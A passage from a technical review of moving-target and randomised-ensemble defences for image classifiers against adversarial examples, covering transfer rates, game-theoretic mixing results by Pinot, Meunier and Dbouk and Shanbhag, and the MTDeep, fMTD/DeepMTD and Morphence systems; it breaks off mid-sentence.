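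Larger differences in architecture can matter more. In Mahmood's comparison, a ResNet's examples fooled a large vision transformer about as rarely as one DVERGE model's examples fool another, although neither the ResNet nor the transformer was trained with a diversity term. But the ResNet and the transformer also differed in pretraining, which had a separate effect in the deepfake-detector study.

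The evidence for the other sources of difference comes from small models. Training models on separate data reduced transfer in the 2013 MNIST experiments but did not stop the attacks that Demontis and colleagues tried on digits. Decision trees resisted attacks made on other models only in Android malware detection, where the attacker could change few features. There is therefore little reason to expect that adding trees to a pool of modern image classifiers would protect it.

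## What an attacker loses when the model changes

By the time a defender replaces a model, an attacker may have a copy of it, adversarial examples that fool it, and a record of past queries and answers. All three keep some value after the replacement, but how much depends on how closely the new model resembles the old one.

### What survives a replacement

When the defender replaces the model, an attacker's copy of the old model becomes a surrogate for the new one. For small perturbations, the attack keeps a fraction of its white-box damage equal to the alignment between the two models' gradients. The attacker also can no longer test examples reliably, because an example that fools the copy may not fool the new model.

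An attacker who trained a surrogate on the old model's outputs usually loses less, because the surrogate only approximated that model. If its examples fooled the old model on 80% of images and fool the new one on 70%, the attacker's success rate has fallen by 10 percentage points. An attacker who built a surrogate from public data and never sent a query has no information from the old model that could become outdated. The new model is harder for that attacker to fool only if it is more robust than the old one or happens to resemble the surrogate less.

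When the model changes, the share of an attacker's working adversarial examples that still work is the transfer rate from the old model to the new one. Mahmood and colleagues measured a rate of 85.7% between two separately trained copies of ResNet-164. The rate was 3% to 6% between networks trained with DVERGE to fail on different inputs.

Examples that survive one replacement are more likely than average to survive the next. Suppose half of the 1,000 examples have a 90% chance of surviving any replacement and the other half have a 10% chance. The first replacement leaves 450 + 50 = 500. The second leaves 405 + 5 = 410 of those 500, so the survival rate rises from 50% to 82%. A defender who measures transfer only on freshly made examples will therefore overestimate the protection that later replacements give. The attacker needs about one query per example to find out which ones survived.

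When the model changes, an attacker can still use the old model's labels for ordinary images to train a surrogate for the new one, because those labels describe the task. If both models are 95% accurate, they agree on at least 90% of images. The old answers to queries near the decision boundary become outdated to the extent that the boundary has moved, but they may still give the attacker a useful starting point. Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST that two models' boundaries usually lie closer to each other than to the image, so an attacker who has reached the old boundary has usually covered most of the distance to the new one.

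### Fine-tuning from the same base

A defender who replaces models often will be tempted to fine-tune each one from the same base, because training from scratch is expensive. The first-order formula suggests that this may take little away from the attacker. Let $g$ be the old model's gradient, and suppose that fine-tuning adds to it a perpendicular change $r$ times as long as $g$. The alignment between the old and new gradients is then

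$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

If the change is half as long as the old gradient, the cosine between the old and new gradients is 0.89. If it is equally long, the cosine is 0.71, so the old attack direction still does 71% as much damage as the best new one. In the earlier linear example, the attack needed a cosine above 0.4, so the change would have to be about 2.3 times as long as the old gradient before the old attack failed.

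Experiments give only indirect evidence of how well adversarial examples transfer from a model to its fine-tuned successor. In Mahmood's comparison, most examples transferred to a separately trained copy, and in the deepfake study, shared pretraining raised transfer. A fine-tuned successor has more in common with the original model than a separately trained copy does, so examples probably transfer to it at least as often, unless the defender deliberately trains it to resist them. The defender has both sets of weights and can measure the transfer rate before deploying the new model.

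### A timeline of queries

A defence that replaces its model on a schedule also leaves the attacker time to work on each model. Let $Q$ be the query budget, the number of queries the defence answers before each replacement, and let $n$ be the number an attacker needs for a first success against a fixed model. Suppose that $Q = 10{,}000$ and $n = 2{,}000$ and, for now, that every query comes from the attacker.

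| Queries so far | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The defender puts model A into service and the attack begins |
| 2,000 | The attacker has an example that fools model A |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | The same example works every time |
| 10,000 | Model B replaces model A, and the example still works with a probability equal to the transfer rate |
| 12,000 | The attacker has an example for model B, even if nothing carried over |

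The replacement comes 8,000 queries after the first success, too late to prevent it. If the attack starts with fewer than 2,000 queries left in model A's service, the replacement interrupts it once. Even if the attacker then loses all progress, they succeed against model B after fewer than 4,000 queries in total. As long as $n$ is below $Q$, replacement can delay a first success but can't prevent it.

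On a public service, however, the budget counts everyone's queries. If the attacker sends a tenth of them, they get 1,000 queries between replacements and need 2,000. Whether they ever succeed then depends on how much progress carries over. Suppose, as a simplification, that a fraction $c$ of all progress survives each replacement. If the attacker can send $a$ queries to each model, their progress never exceeds

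$$a + ca + c^2a + \dots = \frac{a}{1-c}.$$

With $a = 1{,}000$ and $c = 0.5$, progress approaches 2,000 but never reaches it. With $c = 0.6$, progress is 1,000, 1,600 and 1,960 after the first three models, and the attack succeeds on the fourth. A tight query budget therefore gives lasting protection only if successive models also differ enough. An attacker can also raise $a$ by spreading queries over many accounts.

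Replacing the model hinders an attacker more when they have to keep succeeding. If the transfer rate from each model to the next is $T$, the attacker needs a new example with probability $1-T$. If finding one takes $n$ queries, each replacement requires $(1-T)n$ queries on average. With $n = 2{,}000$ and $T = 0.857$, that is 286 queries, or about 3% of a budget of 10,000. With $T = 0.05$, it is 1,900 queries, or 19%. Outside these searches, the attack works as before.

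### Random choice as a game

A defender can deny the attacker that time by using a randomised ensemble, in which only the random choice of model for each query is secret. Dbouk and Shanbhag stress that this choice must not depend on the image. If it followed a known rule based on the pixels, the attacker could look for an altered image that fools the model the rule assigns to it.

In game theory, this is a zero-sum game because the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The defender chooses a classifier, the attacker chooses a perturbation for every image, and the attacker's payoff is the classifier's error rate. A pure strategy is a single fixed option, and a mixed strategy is a random choice among several. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

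Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied this game for two classes. Their attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each image altered or for the distance moved. They proved that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The best attack moves only the images close enough to the decision boundary to cross it, which leaves almost only images of the other class in the strip they came from. The defender's best reply is to relabel that strip, and the original attack is then no longer the best one.

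The proof implies that whenever a defender trains a new model to resist the best attack on the old one, a different attack becomes the best. But it also implies that an attack meant to work on any classifier is always less effective than one tailored to a known classifier, so an attacker who must prepare before the defender chooses a model loses some effectiveness. The proof doesn't quantify this loss.

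Pinot and colleagues also proved that any single classifier $h_1$ can be beaten by randomly mixing it with a second classifier $h_2$, the defender's best reply to the best attack on $h_1$. In their illustration, an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on 8 points. Adversarial training blocks 5 of these attacks and opens 4 new ones, leaving 7. The mixture uses each classifier half the time. Two of the original attacks still always work, while the other six and three new ones work half the time, for an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 successful attacks.

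The general proof depends on a penalty for altering an image. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for each success and loses 0.1 for each image altered. The theorem then requires the defender to use $h_1$ more than 90% of the time. An attack that fools only $h_2$ succeeds less than 10% of the time, so its average gain is smaller than the penalty, while an attack that fools only $h_1$ sometimes fails against the mixture. As the penalty falls towards zero, the required share of $h_1$ rises towards 100% and the mixture becomes almost the same as the single model. The theorem offers no guarantee against an attacker who faces no penalty. It also assumes that the attacker does not randomise.

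### When the attacker randomises too

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops both the penalty and the ban on randomising. It explains the game with an example in which each image is a single number. Class A is always 0, and class B is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The two classes are equally common, and the attacker can move any number by at most 1. The first classifier answers B for numbers below −½, and the second answers B for numbers above +½.

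Without an attack, each classifier misses half of class B, so it is wrong a quarter of the time. An attacker can make either one wrong every time. Against the first, the attacker moves class A from 0 to −1 and the −1s of class B to 0. The +1s can stay where they are because the classifier already gets them wrong.

If the defender tosses a coin to choose between the two classifiers, moving class B to 0 still fools both. For class A, the attacker has to choose between −1, which fools only the first classifier, and +1, which fools only the second, so the attack on class A works half the time. The total risk is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

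A defender who knows that the attacker always moves class A to +1 can reduce the risk further, to ½, by using only the first classifier. An attacker who tosses a coin between −1 and +1 prevents this, because the risk is then ¾ whichever classifier the defender uses. Meunier and colleagues proved that, in general, the lowest risk a randomising defender can guarantee equals the highest risk a randomising attacker can guarantee without knowing the defender's choice. The proof requires only mild conditions on the loss, which ordinary error counts on standard neural networks satisfy.

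Their result limits what secrecy can achieve. Let $V_{\text{det}}$ be the lowest adversarial risk of any single available model, and $V_{\text{rand}}$ that of the best mixture. However the defender hides or varies the choice, an attacker who randomises well can guarantee a risk of at least $V_{\text{rand}}$, so the defender can reduce the risk by at most $V_{\text{det}} - V_{\text{rand}}$. This difference is a quarter in the example. It may be zero for other models, and Meunier and colleagues left open exactly when it is positive. When they trained small pools of networks on CIFAR10, randomising raised robust accuracy by just over one point, and training time was roughly four times as long for two models. Finding the best mixture is also difficult. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) describes many of the general algorithms for such equilibria as impractical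 or infeasible here.

### A fixed classifier outside the pool

Both classifiers in the example are poor choices. A classifier that always answers A is wrong on all of class B, so its risk is ½ whatever the attacker does. That is lower than the mixture's risk of ¾ under attack, but higher than the mixture's risk of ¼ when nobody attacks.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, found conditions under which a random mixture of models beats every model in its pool. They also found that, with two classes, for any mixture there is a fixed classifier that does at least as well, though it may lie outside the pool.

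To see why the second finding holds, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the mixture predicts B on input $x$. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $h_t$ be the fixed classifier that predicts B when $p(x) > t$. If the true label is B, the best attack on the mixture moves the input to the point within the budget where $p$ takes its lowest value, $p_{\min}$, and the mixture errs there with probability $1 - p_{\min}$. The same point is the best attack on every $h_t$. It causes an error when $t \ge p_{\min}$, which is true for a share $1 - p_{\min}$ of all thresholds. The same reasoning holds for class A. The average risk over all thresholds therefore equals the mixture's risk, so at least one $h_t$ has a risk no higher than the mixture's.

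In the example, every threshold below ½ gives a classifier with risk 1, and every threshold of ½ or more gives the classifier that always answers A, which has risk ½. The average risk is ¾. For a pool of models, $h_t$ takes a vote, weighting each model by how often the defender would draw it, and answers B if B gets more than a share $t$ of the votes. The random draw needs less computation than a vote because it runs only one model per query instead of all of them.

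Neither finding refutes Pinot and colleagues, because their attacker incurs the full penalty for altering an image even when the change fools only some of the models, and the threshold argument leaves out that penalty. The argument also doesn't extend directly to more than two classes, where a single threshold no longer determines the answer. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues say in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) that most of the theory covers only two classes and gives limited insight into problems with more.

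Another way to remove the randomness is to draw several times in advance and always answer with the majority vote of those fixed draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that the resulting classifier's adversarial loss is closely related to the randomized classifier's if the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of attacks it must withstand.

### When mixing two models helps

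Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derived an exact answer for two given models to the question that Meunier and colleagues left open. The result holds for any number of classes and any kind of model. It assumes an attacker who knows both models and the probability of each, faces no penalty and always finds the best perturbation.

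Let the defender use model 1 with probability $q$ and model 2 with probability $1-q$. Every input belongs to one of five groups:

| What the attacker can do | Share of inputs | Chance of an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fool both models with one perturbation | $b$ | 1 |
| Fool either model, but never both with one perturbation | $s$ | the larger of $q$ and $1-q$ |
| Fool only model 1 | $a_1$ | $q$ |
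| Fool only model 2 | $a_2$ | $1-q$ |
| Fool neither | the rest | 0 |

An input that a model gets wrong without any change counts as one on which the attacker can fool it. The models' own adversarial risks are $R_1 = b + s + a_1$ and $R_2 = b + s + a_2$. The mixture's risk is

$$R(q) = b + s\max(q, 1-q) + a_1 q + a_2(1-q).$$

If $q$ rises above ½, the risk changes at the rate $s + a_1 - a_2$. If it falls below ½, the risk changes at the rate $s - a_1 + a_2$. Both rates are positive when $s$ exceeds the difference between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which equals the difference between the models' risks. Mixing therefore helps only if

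$$s > |R_1 - R_2|,$$

and the best mixture then uses each model half the time, with risk

$$R(\tfrac12) = \tfrac12\,(R_1 + R_2 - s).$$

Otherwise the defender does best to use the more robust model alone. Unequal weights such as 80 to 20 are never uniquely best. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that Vorobeychik and Li reached a similar conclusion in 2014 for a different problem, in which the attacker queries the classifier to try to reverse-engineer it.

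Suppose both models have a risk of 0.5. If $s = 0.3$, the mixture's risk is (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35. If $s = 0.05$, it is 0.475, only slightly lower than either model's alone.

If the risks are instead 0.5 and 0.9, $s$ has to exceed 0.4. With $s = 0.3$, an equal mixture has a risk of 0.55, so the defender should use only the first model. $s$ can't exceed the smaller risk, 0.5, and even at that value the mixture's risk is 0.45, so a much weaker second model can add very little.

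The formula also gives the attacker's loss from not knowing which model will answer. An attacker who knew could tailor every example to that model, and their average success would be $(R_1 + R_2)/2$. If the defender picks each model with equal probability and hides the choice, average success falls by $s/2$. In the first example, an attacker who always has time to study the model in service succeeds on half of all inputs, however often the defender alternates between the two models. The 35% limit applies only to an attacker who must commit to an example before the model is drawn.

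These results cast doubt on the mixture that Pinot and colleagues tested, which used its second model 20% of the time. They reported 55% accuracy under attack on CIFAR10, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that this training method leaves the second model with an adversarial risk of 1, meaning that an attacker can fool it on every input. The attacker can target the first model on the inputs where it can be fooled, which are at least 58% of the total, and succeed at least 80% of the time. On the other inputs, the attacker can target the second model and succeed 20% of the time. The mixture's risk is therefore at least 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.548, so its true accuracy under attack is at most about 45%, and the attack in the original test must have missed adversarial examples.

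### Larger pools

For $M$ models, order the adversarial risks from lowest to highest, $R_1 \le R_2 \le \dots \le R_M$. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, whatever the draw probabilities,

$$\min_{k}\frac{R_k}{k} \;\le\; R(q) \;\le\; R_M.$$

The lower limit comes from the defender's best case, in which no perturbation fools more than one model. If the defender draws equally from the $k$ most robust models, each attack then fools one model in $k$. If the more robust models fail only where the less robust ones do, such attacks exist for a share $R_k$ of inputs, where $R_k$ is the risk of the least robust model in the draw. The overall risk is therefore $R_k/k$. For three models with risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the ratios are 0.4, 0.25 and 0.3. The limit is the smallest ratio, 0.25, which the defender reaches by drawing only from the first two models.

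As a rule of thumb, Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest that model $m+1$ should have at most $1 + 1/m$ times the risk of model $m$. A second model with more than twice the first one's risk can't help. Under this rule, the tenth model's risk should be at most about 11% higher than the ninth's.

If all $M$ models are fully vulnerable, every risk is 1 and the limit is $1/M$. The same limit follows more simply from the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. The defender must use at least one model with probability $1/M$ or more, and the attacker can build an example for that model. The attacker therefore has at least a 20% chance per attempt against five such models, and at least a 1% chance against a hundred. If one model has a risk of 0.3 and all the others are fully vulnerable, the pool needs at least four models before it could do better than the robust model alone.

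The upper limit means that drawing a model at random is never less robust than always using the weakest one. If all the models are about equally robust, drawing among them can't lower robustness much. An ensemble that averages its members' outputs has no such guarantee, though it may still be more robust in practice.

But neither limit guarantees that a pool will beat its best member. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) derives a different kind of guarantee, for a single network with random noise added to the image. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most $\epsilon$, the attack raises the error rate by at most $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\epsilon = \sigma$, that is 38 percentage points. The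 bound holds for any network, although the noise can itself cause errors. No similar bound covers an arbitrary pool, since one perturbation may fool every model in it.

### Why transfer keeps real pools far from the limit

A pool of fully vulnerable models reaches the limit of $1/M$ only if no perturbation fools two of them on the same input. Dissimilar gradients are not enough. The earlier case of two linear models with perpendicular gradients extends to any number of models. If every decision boundary is a distance $m$ from the image, an attacker can cross $k$ of them at once by adding $k$ perpendicular steps of length $m$, for a total length of $m\sqrt{k}$. A perturbation budget of $\epsilon$ can therefore fool $(\epsilon/m)^2$ models, rounded down. With a budget of $2m$, one perturbation fools four models, so against a pool of five it succeeds 80% of the time, although the lower limit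 is 20%.

Low transfer rates between pairs of models don't guarantee a large $s$ either. Both members of Mahmood's ensemble were fully vulnerable, so an equal draw between them has a risk of $1 - s/2$. The joint attack's 91.8% success rate therefore puts $s$ at most at about 0.16, far below the value of about 0.74 that the 26.3% transfer rate on ImageNet might suggest.

Dbouk and Shanbhag say that $s$ is very difficult to make large in practice, compared with the models' own risks, because adversarial examples transfer. Adversarial training lowers those risks but also seems to make networks rely on similar features, which would tend to lower $s$. In their tests on CIFAR10, the best pools of four or five adversarially trained networks were only 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate under attack than a single network. The largest gain came with five ResNet-20s, the first of which had an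 adversarial risk of 58% on its own. If the other four had been equally robust and no perturbation had fooled more than one of the five, the pool's risk could have been as low as 11.6%, but it was 52.7%.

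## Systems that change the deployed model

The main moving-target defences for classifiers date from 2017 to 2022, before Dbouk and Shanbhag published their exact condition for when mixing two models helps. Their designers worked mostly from measured transfer rates and built quite different systems. MTDeep keeps a few networks and varies only which one classifies each input. fMTD and Morphence repeatedly generate new networks, while StratDef can combine neural networks with decision trees and other kinds of classifier. The designers tested their own systems, mostly against attackers who did not adapt to the defence.

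### MTDeep: a game sets the odds

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) uses game theory to set the probability that each network in a randomised ensemble classifies a given image. The networks never change, and only the choice of network for each image is secret. The attacker may know all the networks, and can work out the probabilities by watching the system for long enough.

The researchers describe this as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing their own. Here the defender commits to the probabilities, and the attacker responds with the most damaging attack. The game is Bayesian because the defender is uncertain who sent an image, and most senders may be ordinary users who want the right label.

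Let $\alpha$ be the probability that an image comes from an attacker, and $x_n$ the probability that network $n$ answers. $A_n$ is that network's accuracy on normal images, and $R_{n,u}$ its accuracy on images altered by attack $u$. The defender looks for the probabilities that give

$$\max_x\;\Big[(1-\alpha)\sum_n x_n A_n \;+\; \alpha \min_u \sum_n x_n R_{n,u}\Big].$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, the best strategy is to use the most accurate network every time. As $\alpha$ rises, accuracy under the worst attack gets more weight.

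Sengupta and colleagues trained three networks on MNIST: a convolutional one, a fully connected one, and a recurrent one, which reads the image as a sequence. They attacked each with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.3 and tested the altered images on all three. These are the accuracies that enter the game:

| Network that answers | Attack on the convolutional | Attack on the fully connected | Attack on the recurrent | Normal images |
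| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 11.6% | 47.5% | 74.7% | 99.1% |
| Fully connected | 36.4% | 2.0% | 38.1% | 98.3% |
| Recurrent | 35.7% | 24.1% | 9.7% | 98.7% |

Suppose every image comes from an attacker and the defender has only the convolutional and recurrent networks. If the defender uses the convolutional network with probability $q$ and the recurrent network otherwise, the percentage of images classified correctly is $35.7 - 24.1q$ under the attack built on the convolutional network and $9.7 + 65q$ under the attack built on the recurrent network. The two are equal when $q$ is about 0.29, where the ensemble classifies 28.7% of images correctly under either attack. If $q$ is higher, the attacker would do better by building the attack on the convolutional network, and if it is lower, by building it on the recurrent network.

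With all three networks, the best probabilities are 27.4%, 6.1% and 66.5%, and accuracy is about 29.2% under every attack in the table. Including the fully connected network therefore raises accuracy by only half a percentage point. The best single network would get 11.6%, and choosing among the three with equal probability would get 24.5%.

The ImageNet test used six convolutional networks. To save time, the attacker used one universal perturbation for each network, a single pattern that fools that network on most images. No pixel could change by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale. The best mixture used four of the six networks and kept 42% accuracy under attack, compared with 22% for the best single network and 35% for choosing networks with equal probability. It left out VGG-16, which is almost as vulnerable to the perturbation built for its close relative VGG-19 as to its own. On normal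 images, the mixture's accuracy was about 92%, compared with 95.5% for the best single network.

These figures hold only for the attacks in the table, each of which was built on one network. An attack that reduced every network's accuracy to 10% would also reduce the ensemble's to 10%, whatever the choice of probabilities. Sengupta and colleagues did not try to build such an attack, and the MNIST attacks in the table took only one step.

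They summarise a pool's diversity with a number they call differential immunity. For each attack $u$, let $H_u$ be the percentage of images on which it fools the most affected network, and $L_u$ the percentage for the least affected one. Differential immunity is then

$$\delta = \min_u \left(1 - \frac{L_u}{H_u + 1}\right).$$

For the MNIST pool, this value is 0.29. The attack on the convolutional network determines it, because that attack fools the convolutional network on 88.4% of images and the least affected network on 63.6%. A low value is a useful warning, but a high one can mislead because the formula uses only the most and least affected networks. An attack that always fooled five of six networks and never the sixth would give the maximum value of 1, even though it would succeed five times out of six if the defence picked each network with equal probability.

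A further experiment combined MTDeep with adversarial training, but its results are hard to use. The reported error under the worst attack was about 24% for MTDeep and 20% for the convolutional network alone. If the game is solved correctly, MTDeep can't do worse than its best network, since it could be set to use only that network. According to the published table of accuracies, choosing each network with equal probability gives an error of about 23%, while the best mixture gives 16%. The strongest attack in this experiment covered only 20 images, so the difference between 16% and 20% is less than one image.

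MTDeep takes little computation to run, because only one network processes each image and there are no new ones to train. EI-MTD, which Qian and colleagues designed for small devices, sets its probabilities with the same kind of game. *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) describes EI-MTD as using a large teacher network in the cloud to train several smaller student networks to imitate it, with an added term that keeps the students different. The designers adversarially train only the teacher, which saves time, but the students inherit its loss of accuracy on normal images.

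### fMTD and DeepMTD: new models on every device

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, objected that an attacker might fool all of MTDeep's few known networks at once. They also pointed out that a single network's answer doesn't reveal whether an attack is under way. Their system, fMTD, is for devices such as cars that read road signs. It starts from the manufacturer's network, which they assume the attacker has stolen along with the training data. Each device then makes its own variants, called fork models, which the attacker doesn't have.

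To make a fork, the device adds random noise to every weight of the factory model, then retrains the result on the original data to repair the damage. For a layer whose weights form the matrix $M$, the noise is uniform between $w\min(M)$ and $w\max(M)$, where $w$ sets its strength. If the weights run from −0.5 to 0.4 and $w$ is 0.2, each weight shifts by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.08. Retraining stops once accuracy on held-out images has not improved for five passes through the data.

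With $w$ between 0.1 and 0.3, retraining took 11 to 18 passes, compared with 22 to 44 for training from scratch. An embedded computer of the kind used in cars made 20 forks for road signs in about 45 minutes. A car could do this after each software update, or overnight while charging, and replace its oldest fork each time. Since every car has its own forks, an altered sign that fools one car might not fool another.

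All the forks classify each image, and the most common label wins the vote. The device also treats disagreement as a sign of attack. At the strictest setting, it flags an image if any fork disagrees, and at looser settings it accepts the image if, say, more than 60% of the forks agree. A human can then classify the flagged images, or the device can act on the vote.

To test this, Song and colleagues used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest perturbation leading to a chosen wrong label $t$:

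$$\min_\delta\;\|\delta\| + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z_i$ is the network's score for label $i$, and the constant $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed. The setting $\kappa$ determines how far the wrong label's score must exceed the highest other score. The researchers set it to 0, so once the two scores are equal, widening the gap does not improve the search's objective. The altered image ends up barely across the decision boundary, and researchers have known since the first MNIST experiments that such examples rarely transfer.

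The low transfer rates that fMTD relies on partly reflect this choice. All the examples fooled the factory model, but they fooled a newly trained network of the same architecture only 6.7% of the time on MNIST, 17.3% on CIFAR10 and 7.2% on German road signs. On CIFAR10, the rate rose steadily as the researchers increased $\kappa$ and allowed larger distortions.

With 20 newly trained networks, 51% of the adversarial examples caused some disagreement. The networks agreed on the other 49%, and their label was right in 99.5% of those cases, so only about one example in 400 produced a wrong label without any disagreement. Fooled networks also tended to give different wrong labels, which helps the vote.

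Forks did nearly as well. With 3 forks the alarm detected about half of the attacks, and with 20 it detected more than 90% at most noise settings. At the best noise settings, the vote correctly labelled 98% of adversarial examples on CIFAR10 and on road signs without human help. On MNIST the forks did worse, and only networks trained from scratch came close to 100%.

The alarm also goes off for normal images. At the strictest setting, it did so for more than 20% of CIFAR10 images, because the forks were only about 80% accurate and often disagreed even without an attack. The balance was better for road signs, where the driver would have to check the 4% of normal signs that set off false alarms. Assuming the driver never makes mistakes, the system was over 99% accurate on normal signs and classified nearly all the altered ones correctly.

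### Stopping once enough forks agree

Running 20 networks on every image is slow, and running them side by side saved little on the small computer in these tests. The researchers therefore ran them one after another and stopped early when they could:

1. Pick three forks at random and let them classify the image.
2. If the share that agrees on one label is above a threshold, accept that label and stop.
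3. Otherwise add another randomly chosen fork and check again.
4. If all 20 have answered without reaching the threshold, raise the alarm.

Suppose agreement must exceed 80%, and two of the first three forks classify an image as "stop sign" while the third classifies it as "yield". Agreement is 67%, so the device adds a fork. If every later fork outputs "stop sign", agreement rises to 75%, then 80%, then 83%, and the device accepts the image after six forks instead of 20.

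At a threshold of 50%, the device used an average of 3.08 forks and took about a fifth of the time it needed to run all 20 side by side. When all the answers had to match, it used an average of 8.37 forks and took about half as long as running all 20. In that case a single different answer makes agreement impossible, so the device runs either a few forks or all 20. For 68% of images, it needed only three.

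Early stopping lowered accuracy on normal road signs by about 0.1 points. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, it lowered the share of attacks the system withstood by 2.2 points. It saves time only on average, because a suspicious image can still require all 20 forks. A car that has to react by a deadline must therefore allow enough time to run them all.

### An attacker who copies the workflow

The 2019 tests used examples built on the factory model alone. In the 2021 version (DeepMTD), Song and colleagues considered an attacker who also knows how the defence works. This attacker makes 20 forks from the stolen factory model and training data, then searches for one small perturbation that raises the score of the chosen wrong label in all 20. These forks differ from those in the victim's car but are made in the same way.

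| Result | MNIST | CIFAR10 | Road signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory-model examples that fool a new network | 6.7% | 17.3% | 7.2% |
| 20-fork examples that fool a new network | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| 20-fork examples that fool the attacker's own set | 50% | 57% | 52% |
| 20-fork examples that raise DeepMTD's alarm | 87% | 91% | 94% |

Copying the workflow multiplied the transfer rate by three to seven. On road signs, examples did about as well on a network the attacker had never seen (51%) as on the attacker's own set (52%), though the measures differ slightly because the first covers a single network and the second a set of 20. Keeping the exact weights secret therefore seems to have added little protection there. The difficulty of fooling many networks with one very small perturbation limited the attack, and an attacker willing to make larger changes might do better.

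The alarm still caught most of these examples. In tests on 100 images from each of three datasets, with 20 forks and a noise setting of 0.3, it missed 13, 9 and 6 examples, and the vote mislabelled 2, 3 and 5 of those. On road signs, the vote therefore mislabelled five of the six missed examples, whereas it had correctly labelled all the missed examples built on the factory model.

These results depend on a sensitive alarm and a human who responds to it. When the researchers made the alarm less sensitive, so that only about 2% of normal road signs set it off, the system withstood 72% of the attacks, compared with 98.9% for examples built on the factory model. Networks trained from scratch withstood 99% at a false-alarm rate of 4%, but they take longer to train.

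Another attacker had only the training data and used it to build a universal perturbation for road signs. The perturbation fooled a new network almost as often (37% of the time) as the network it was built on (38%). DeepMTD withstood this attack 84% of the time when it raised false alarms on 5% of normal signs, and 95% of the time when it raised them on 11%.

### Morphence: a pool that expires

Amich and Eshete designed Morphence for an online service that anyone can query. Morphence answers queries with a pool of student models and replaces the entire pool when the query budget runs out. The service trains the next pools in advance.

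The defender makes a pool of student models in three steps. It first creates each student by adding random noise to the weights of a base model. It then retrains each student on a differently shifted or rotated version of the training images, so that the students differ more from one another. Finally, it adversarially trains some of the students, but not the others, because this would lower their accuracy on normal images.

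All the students classify each image, and Morphence returns the answer of the most confident one. The idea is that ordinary students will be most confident on normal images and adversarially trained students on altered ones. But one student can outweigh all the others. If nine students give the right label with 95% confidence and one gives a wrong label with 99%, Morphence returns the wrong label.

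The rule also involves no randomness, so the same image always gets the same answer until the pool expires. Until then, the attacker faces, in effect, one fixed classifier. Amich and Eshete expect repeated attacks to fail because the target isn't stable, but the target changes only when the pool is replaced.

How often replacement can happen depends on computing power. Let $K$ be the number of pools in reserve, $T_n$ the time it takes to make a new pool and $T_q$ the time it takes to answer one query. The designers recommend the smallest budget that keeps the reserve from running out before the next pool is ready:

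$$Q = \frac{T_n}{K\,T_q}.$$

If making a pool takes an hour, a query takes a hundredth of a second and five pools are in reserve, the budget is 72,000 queries. On a busy service, though, all five pools will expire in the time it takes to make one, so the reserve shrinks. With one pool left, the budget is 360,000 queries. The tests used a budget of 1,000, which a busy service could sustain only by making pools far more quickly, for example on many machines at once.

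### Morphence's results

Amich and Eshete tested pools of ten students, with five adversarially trained on MNIST and either eight or nine on CIFAR10. They compared Morphence with a single adversarially trained network. The table gives accuracy, with nine adversarially trained students on CIFAR10:

| Attack | MNIST, one network | MNIST, Morphence | CIFAR10, one network | CIFAR10, Morphence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
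| None | 97.2% | 99.0% | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Fast gradient sign | 42.4% | 71.4% | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0% | 97.8% | 1.3% | 40.9% |
| SPSA, through queries | 59.4% | 97.8% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Fast gradient sign, copied model | 72.8% | 74.1% | 39.3% | 40.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, copied model | 98.6% | 98.8% | 54.7% | 55.0% |

The largest gains are under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but that comparison isn't fair. The researchers call the attack white-box, yet they built the examples used against Morphence on its base model, which is never used to answer queries. The single network evidently faced examples built directly on it, since its accuracy on MNIST was zero. Most of the gap therefore reflects how poorly these examples transfer. In a separate test on MNIST, four student models without adversarial training kept about 91% accuracy under the same attack, but only about 18% under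 the fast gradient sign method, whose examples transfer more easily.

In the last two rows, the attacker trained a surrogate on the service's answers and attacked the surrogate. This comparison is fairer to the single network, and Morphence did at most 1.6 points better in it. SPSA estimates gradients from the service's answers, so it tests the complete system, including the confidence rule. Against SPSA, Morphence's advantage was large on MNIST but less than four points on CIFAR10. The budget of 1,000 was a count of test images and apparently excluded the many extra queries that SPSA sends for each one. A budget that included them would have interrupted the attack.

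To measure the effect of replacing the pool, they built adversarial examples with SPSA against one pool and submitted the successful ones to the next four. On MNIST, 87% stopped working. On CIFAR10 only 21% did, so an attacker could keep using the other 79% after the whole pool had changed.

The common base model is a likely cause. Amich and Eshete measured how often an example that fooled one student also fooled another, before any adversarial training:

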